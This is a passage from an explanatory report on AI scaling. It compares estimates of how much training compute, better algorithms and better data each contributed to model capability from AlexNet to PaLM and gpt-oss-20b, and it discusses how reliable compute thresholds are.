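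A model's score also depends on more than its training compute. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from training compute and the amount of relevant text the user supplies. More of either raises the score until the gains level off or the text exceeds the model's context window. The researchers fitted the formula to versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and it also worked on other models whose training compute varied by a factor of a thousand.

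Loss, which many of these forecasts rely on, can also be misleading. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two models that predicted text equally well but performed very differently on tasks, because the tasks differed from the text they had trained on. Du's threshold would not have distinguished these models, since their losses were the same.

Epoch AI's estimates of commercial models' training compute, based on their test scores, showed a strong relationship between compute and scores but were far too imprecise to rank two similar models. GPT-5 probably beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. A hundredfold difference in compute between two models of the same period is still a good guide to which will score higher, but a twofold difference is a very poor one.

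## Separating compute from better algorithms and data

GPT-5 probably beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute because OpenAI had better training methods. Researchers usually measure such improvements by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one's score. A method that needs a tenth of the FLOP has ten times the algorithmic efficiency. The term is slightly misleading because many studies include gains from better data.

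### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy again

The cleanest measurement comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained open-source versions of well-known image classifiers on ImageNet until they matched a retrained AlexNet, which had the right category among its first five guesses for 79.1% of photographs. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the arithmetic per image by the number of images and the number of passes it needed. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. That reduction would have cut Krizhevsky's training run from five or six days to about three hours on the same two graphics cards.

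| Network | Fewer passes | Less arithmetic per pass | Less compute overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

GoogLeNet did more arithmetic per pass over the training data than AlexNet but learned in far fewer passes. EfficientNet-b0 needed four passes, each with half as much arithmetic as AlexNet's. Hernandez and Brown credit these savings to several inventions, including sparser connections, batch normalisation (rescaling the numbers that pass between layers) and residual connections (letting a layer's input skip past it). They tested few of these separately, so how much each contributed is mostly a guess.

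Every network was trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, so better data cannot explain any of the 44-fold gain. Few studies in this literature hold the training data fixed.

The number still depends on choices that have little to do with progress. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if Krizhevsky had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the training steps shrink in the newer networks, which often raised those networks' measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

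The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on the accuracy target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because an old network can reach it with a little more compute. A hard target makes them seem to explain nearly everything, because the old network might never reach it. When Hernandez and Brown tried a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, they found a tenfold gain in four years, almost the same rate as with their easier target. In translation they found a 61-fold gain in three years, so the rate for images doesn't carry over to other tasks.

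### Inferring efficiency from published results

Few people retrain old models, so later studies use developers' published results. These studies fit a scaling law that includes the date as a variable, then calculate how much less compute models need each year to reach the same performance.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms halved the compute required for ImageNet every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time gives a gain of about 650-fold, compared with the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured directly. The interval is wide enough to include both rates.

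Erdil and Besiroglu also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for progress among algorithms, compute and data. The method adds the factors in every possible order and averages the effect of each, which helps when one factor contributes more if another is present. Algorithms and compute received roughly equal credit.

For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and let the model size and the amount of data count for more each year:

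effective parameters = N × e^(gt)

effective data = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are rates estimated from the results. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h on top of any growth in N and D. The formula was fitted to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, judged by how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

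Compute grew alongside other improvements for a decade, so a regression has trouble separating the effect of one from the other. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho and colleagues also tried versions of the formula in which newer methods benefit more from extra compute, and these predicted the published results almost as well as the version they chose. We therefore can't tell from those results whether a method from 2022 beats one from 2012 by a fixed factor or by a factor that grows with the size of the training run.

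### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Any single benchmark is useful for only a few years, which limits studies of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if both overlap with others that did. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

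where k says how much capability extra compute buys and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes with the same training method, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a saving of about 6 times a year. On these figures, better algorithms and data supply a little over half of the yearly rise in capability and larger training runs supply the rest.

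All of this depends on k, which comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply 4- to 5-fold compute savings per year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold savings. The researchers can't explain the difference, and their full range is 1- to 50-fold.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, measured how quickly the compute other developers need to reproduce an ability falls once somebody has reached it. For each score on a combined index of ten benchmarks, he tracked how the least compute used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and an average that he weighted by judgement was close to 60-fold.

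The results for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest comes from a score that Grok 3 reached first, with an enormous training run, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. That difference in compute wasn't the result of a week's progress. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average falls to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold, so the finding doesn't depend on those two models alone. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

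In 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10 times a year, including post-training, but he called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

The most informative new work is an experiment by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), which combined training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained each combination from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, replacing the 2019 text with 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and replacing the model and training method was equivalent to using 3.7 times. Changing both was equivalent to only about 15 times the compute, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44 times given by multiplying the separate gains.

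| Study | Basis | Saving in compute per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retrained image classifiers | 1.7 times | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet results | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
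| Epoch AI | Judgement from earlier studies | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Patel and Han | Retrained small language models | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.7 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from studies measuring different things. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can use distillation, and the usual compute totals don't count all the compute it requires. Anson Ho describes one case in which DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. Post-training also raises benchmark scores a lot but improves text prediction little, so studies based on text prediction miss its gains. Models that reason before answering look even more efficient because they shift some computation from training to use.

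The two lowest estimates come from the two studies that retrained models under controlled conditions. The estimates from the statistical studies may therefore be too high, and the correlation between compute and date gives some reason to think so. But Patel and Han's models were tiny by current standards, and Hernandez and Brown kept the training data fixed. Neither experiment could have detected an improvement that appears only in large training runs.

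Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three estimates, with halving times of 6, 7½ and 8 months. One comes from the text-prediction study, one from the falling price of running open models, and one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They measure different things, so they need not match even if all three are right.

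### Effective compute from 2012 to 2022

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Hernandez and Brown define it as the compute someone would need to reach today's results by scaling up the methods of 2012. They allow more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". For 2012 to 2018, they multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

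The same calculation for AlexNet and PaLM starts from a 5.4-million-fold increase in compute over 114 months. If efficiency doubled every eight months, it doubled 14.25 times, a gain of about 19,500. Multiplying the two gives

5.4 million × 19,500 ≈ 105 billion

Taken literally, the estimate implies that matching PaLM with 2012 methods would have taken about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the largest training run in Epoch AI's data. Compute contributed 22.4 of the 36.7 doublings, or 61%, but the result depends heavily on the assumed halving time.

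| Halving time | Gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months (AlexNet's accuracy) | 140 times | 760 million times | 76% |
| 14 months (slow end for language) | 280 times | 1.5 billion times | 73% |
| 9 months (ImageNet results) | 6,500 times | 35 billion times | 64% |
| 8 months (language) | 19,500 times | 105 billion times | 61% |
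| 5 months (fast end for language) | 7.3 million times | 39 trillion times | 50% |

The total for effective compute varies by a factor of 50,000, but compute's share of the doublings only ranges from half to three quarters. On this method, it is fairly safe to say that compute contributed somewhat more than algorithms and data over the decade, but any particular total is close to meaningless.

### Gains that grow with scale

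The method assumes that a better algorithm cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training new kinds of language model and an old kind, LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), at a range of sizes.

To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach a lower loss, which took larger networks of both kinds, it needed 29 times as much. Most of the other inventions tested, such as newer ways of marking word order, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they made almost no difference to how fast the loss fell as compute increased.

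A little algebra shows why the gap widens. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−a for the old method and as C^−b for the new one, with b larger than a. Setting the two losses equal gives

compute saved by the new method ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

where C is the compute that the new method uses. If b is 1.4 times a, every tenfold increase in compute raises the saving by a factor of 2.5, and a millionfold increase raises it 250-fold. Only if a and b are equal is the saving a constant that anyone can multiply by.

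Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 352. Adopting Chinchilla's balance between parameters and text, which also matters more in larger runs, cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Smaller inventions bring the total gain to 3,360-fold. The 2024 language study implies a gain of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023, about 6.5 times as large. Counted in doublings, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain depends on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

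If the factor of 19,500 applied to a budget the size of AlexNet's, the methods of 2022 would make 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP equivalent to 9 × 10^21. If the gain at that size is a factor of a few tens, the equivalent is around 10^19, hundreds of times less. A small laboratory would therefore have gained much less from the decade's research than the average suggests.

Because the savings from a better algorithm can grow with scale, it is also hard to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. Switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in the small experiments, and by perhaps 350 at the compute budgets of 2023. The extra factor of more than 40 requires both the transformer and the larger budget, so it can't be credited to either alone. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, mixture-of-experts transformers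 of growing size appear to become 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary transformers of the same generation, they are always about twice as efficient, which shows no progress over time.

The large numbers are extrapolations, though. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the curves must be extended across roughly five powers of ten to reach the compute budgets of 2023. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the result a lot, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. There seems to be good evidence for an effect that grows with scale, but not for its estimated size at PaLM's budget.

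### AlexNet with PaLM's budget

In a concrete version of the thought experiment, Krizhevsky has 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2012 but only ImageNet's 1.2 million images. He could use the compute in three ways.

The simplest way to use the extra compute is to train the same network for longer. The compute budget is enough for about 480 million passes over the photographs instead of 90, but AlexNet's accuracy had nearly stopped improving after 62 passes.

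He could also have built a bigger network. If the number of weights had grown in proportion to the arithmetic, it would have had about 330 trillion. The labels on 1.2 million pictures hold far less information than that, about 10 bits each or 1.5 megabytes in total, so the network could have memorised them all without learning much that applied to new photographs. Google later had a mild form of this problem when its larger vision transformer did slightly worse than a smaller one after training on ImageNet alone.

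The last option is to train 5.4 million copies of AlexNet and average their predictions. Averaging the seven networks in the contest entry cut the top-five error only from about 18% to 15.3%. Averaging removes only the mistakes that differ between networks, and AlexNets trained on the same pictures make many of the same mistakes.

Some scaling would have helped. In Hernandez and Brown's tests, VGG-11, a deeper but fairly similar network, was more accurate than AlexNet but used more compute. A reasonable guess is that the best 2012 system trained with PaLM's compute would have had a top-five error of 10% to 15%, though nobody has tried it. ResNet-50 reached about 7% on the same photographs with a tiny fraction of that compute. If the old design could never have reached 7%, the efficiency gain at that accuracy is infinite and effective compute is undefined.

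Hernandez and Brown's definition avoids part of the problem by assuming the 2012 team has whatever extra data it needs. That assumption is generous, because collecting the data took work.

AlexNet could not have generated text at any scale, so an LSTM trained on text is a fairer comparison for PaLM. If modern methods save at least 3,360 times the compute at PaLM's scale, an LSTM with PaLM's training compute would have matched a modern transformer trained with less than 8 × 10^20 FLOP, under half of what GPT-2 used. On that extrapolation, the five-millionfold increase would have produced a fairly weak language model without the transformer.

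### A small open model against PaLM

Recent methods can produce a model that scores higher than PaLM on MMLU with less training compute. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a little over a fifth of PaLM's total. OpenAI reports that it scores about 85% when it reasons at length and about 80% when it reasons briefly, compared with 69.3% for PaLM.

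If gpt-oss-20b had only matched PaLM, with 4.6 times less compute and 3.3 years later, the compute needed for the same performance would have fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year. It did much better than PaLM, so the real factor should be larger. Anson Ho compared gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used a similar amount of compute and scored far lower on MMLU, and estimated a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Part of the gap with PaLM exists because Google gave PaLM too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on.

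The comparison is biased toward the newer model for three reasons. First, gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from compute used after training, which training totals don't include. Second, it may have learned from the outputs of larger OpenAI models, as a commenter on Scher's study suggests. If so, the compute behind it could be many times 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Third, MMLU's questions have been public since 2020, so a model trained in 2025 had far more chances than PaLM to see them, or text written to prepare models for them.

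Leaked questions would matter less on a new test, but PaLM was never tested on the new ones. gpt-oss-20b leads PaLM by 11 to 16 points, so it would probably still match or beat PaLM after a generous allowance for leakage. Distillation is the more serious objection. A small training run can now produce a model of PaLM's quality either way, but if gpt-oss-20b was distilled from a larger model, that model had to be trained first.

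### Two readings of the record

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that use more computation work best in the long run. He wrote that building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a system helps for a while, but simpler systems with more compute eventually do better. After GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen similarly expected language models to keep gaining abilities as they grew larger and trained on more data. Sara Hooker, the critic of compute thresholds, argues that compute is a weak guide to ability and is getting weaker.

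These positions conflict less than they seem to. Sutton is concerned with which kinds of method do best over decades, and a method can do best because it uses compute well, while Hooker is concerned with what can be inferred about a particular model from its FLOP count. PaLM's scores rose with compute across three model sizes trained with the same method, which supports Sutton. The comparison with gpt-oss-20b supports Hooker, because the method changed and ranking the models by compute gave the wrong order.

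People disagree about whether the better algorithms would have arrived without the compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that they mostly wouldn't have, because if computation had stayed expensive, researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind most inventions and would have spent their time on small tweaks with no lasting value. On that view, even the 44-fold gain on ImageNet is partly a product of cheap compute. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so finding out which ones work takes large experiments. This is plausible, but nobody can test it directly.

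It is easier to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale. Repeating the LSTM comparison with a thousand times more compute would settle much of that question. If the gains do depend on scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, progress in algorithms would slow when compute stops growing, and Sutton's reading would have more support.

The role of data does not fit neatly into either account. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better training data explains most of the measured gains, although he sees signs that new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's factor of 12 for data supports his argument for small models. They warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from nearly everything. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs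 possible, since older designs tend to break down as they grow. Measures of compute savings do not capture this benefit.

The best evidence for Hooker's view comes from recent returns to scale. In late 2024, there were reports that AI companies were no longer getting enough out of larger pre-training runs, and according to Transformer, GPT-4.5's cool reception seemed to confirm them. Anson Ho adds that models improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. But GPT-4.5 may have disappointed people because OpenAI had found something cheaper to scale, and reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of compute.

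The evidence fits Sutton's view of how the field advances better than Hooker's, but it favors Hooker on how to judge a single model. Forecasters should still watch compute closely when predicting the best systems of the next few years. To decide whether a particular small model is dangerous, however, evaluators should test it, because the compute needed to match an older model falls quickly. Even at the low end of Scher's results, a 16-fold drop each year, the cost of matching PaLM would fall from millions of dollars to a few thousand in under three years.
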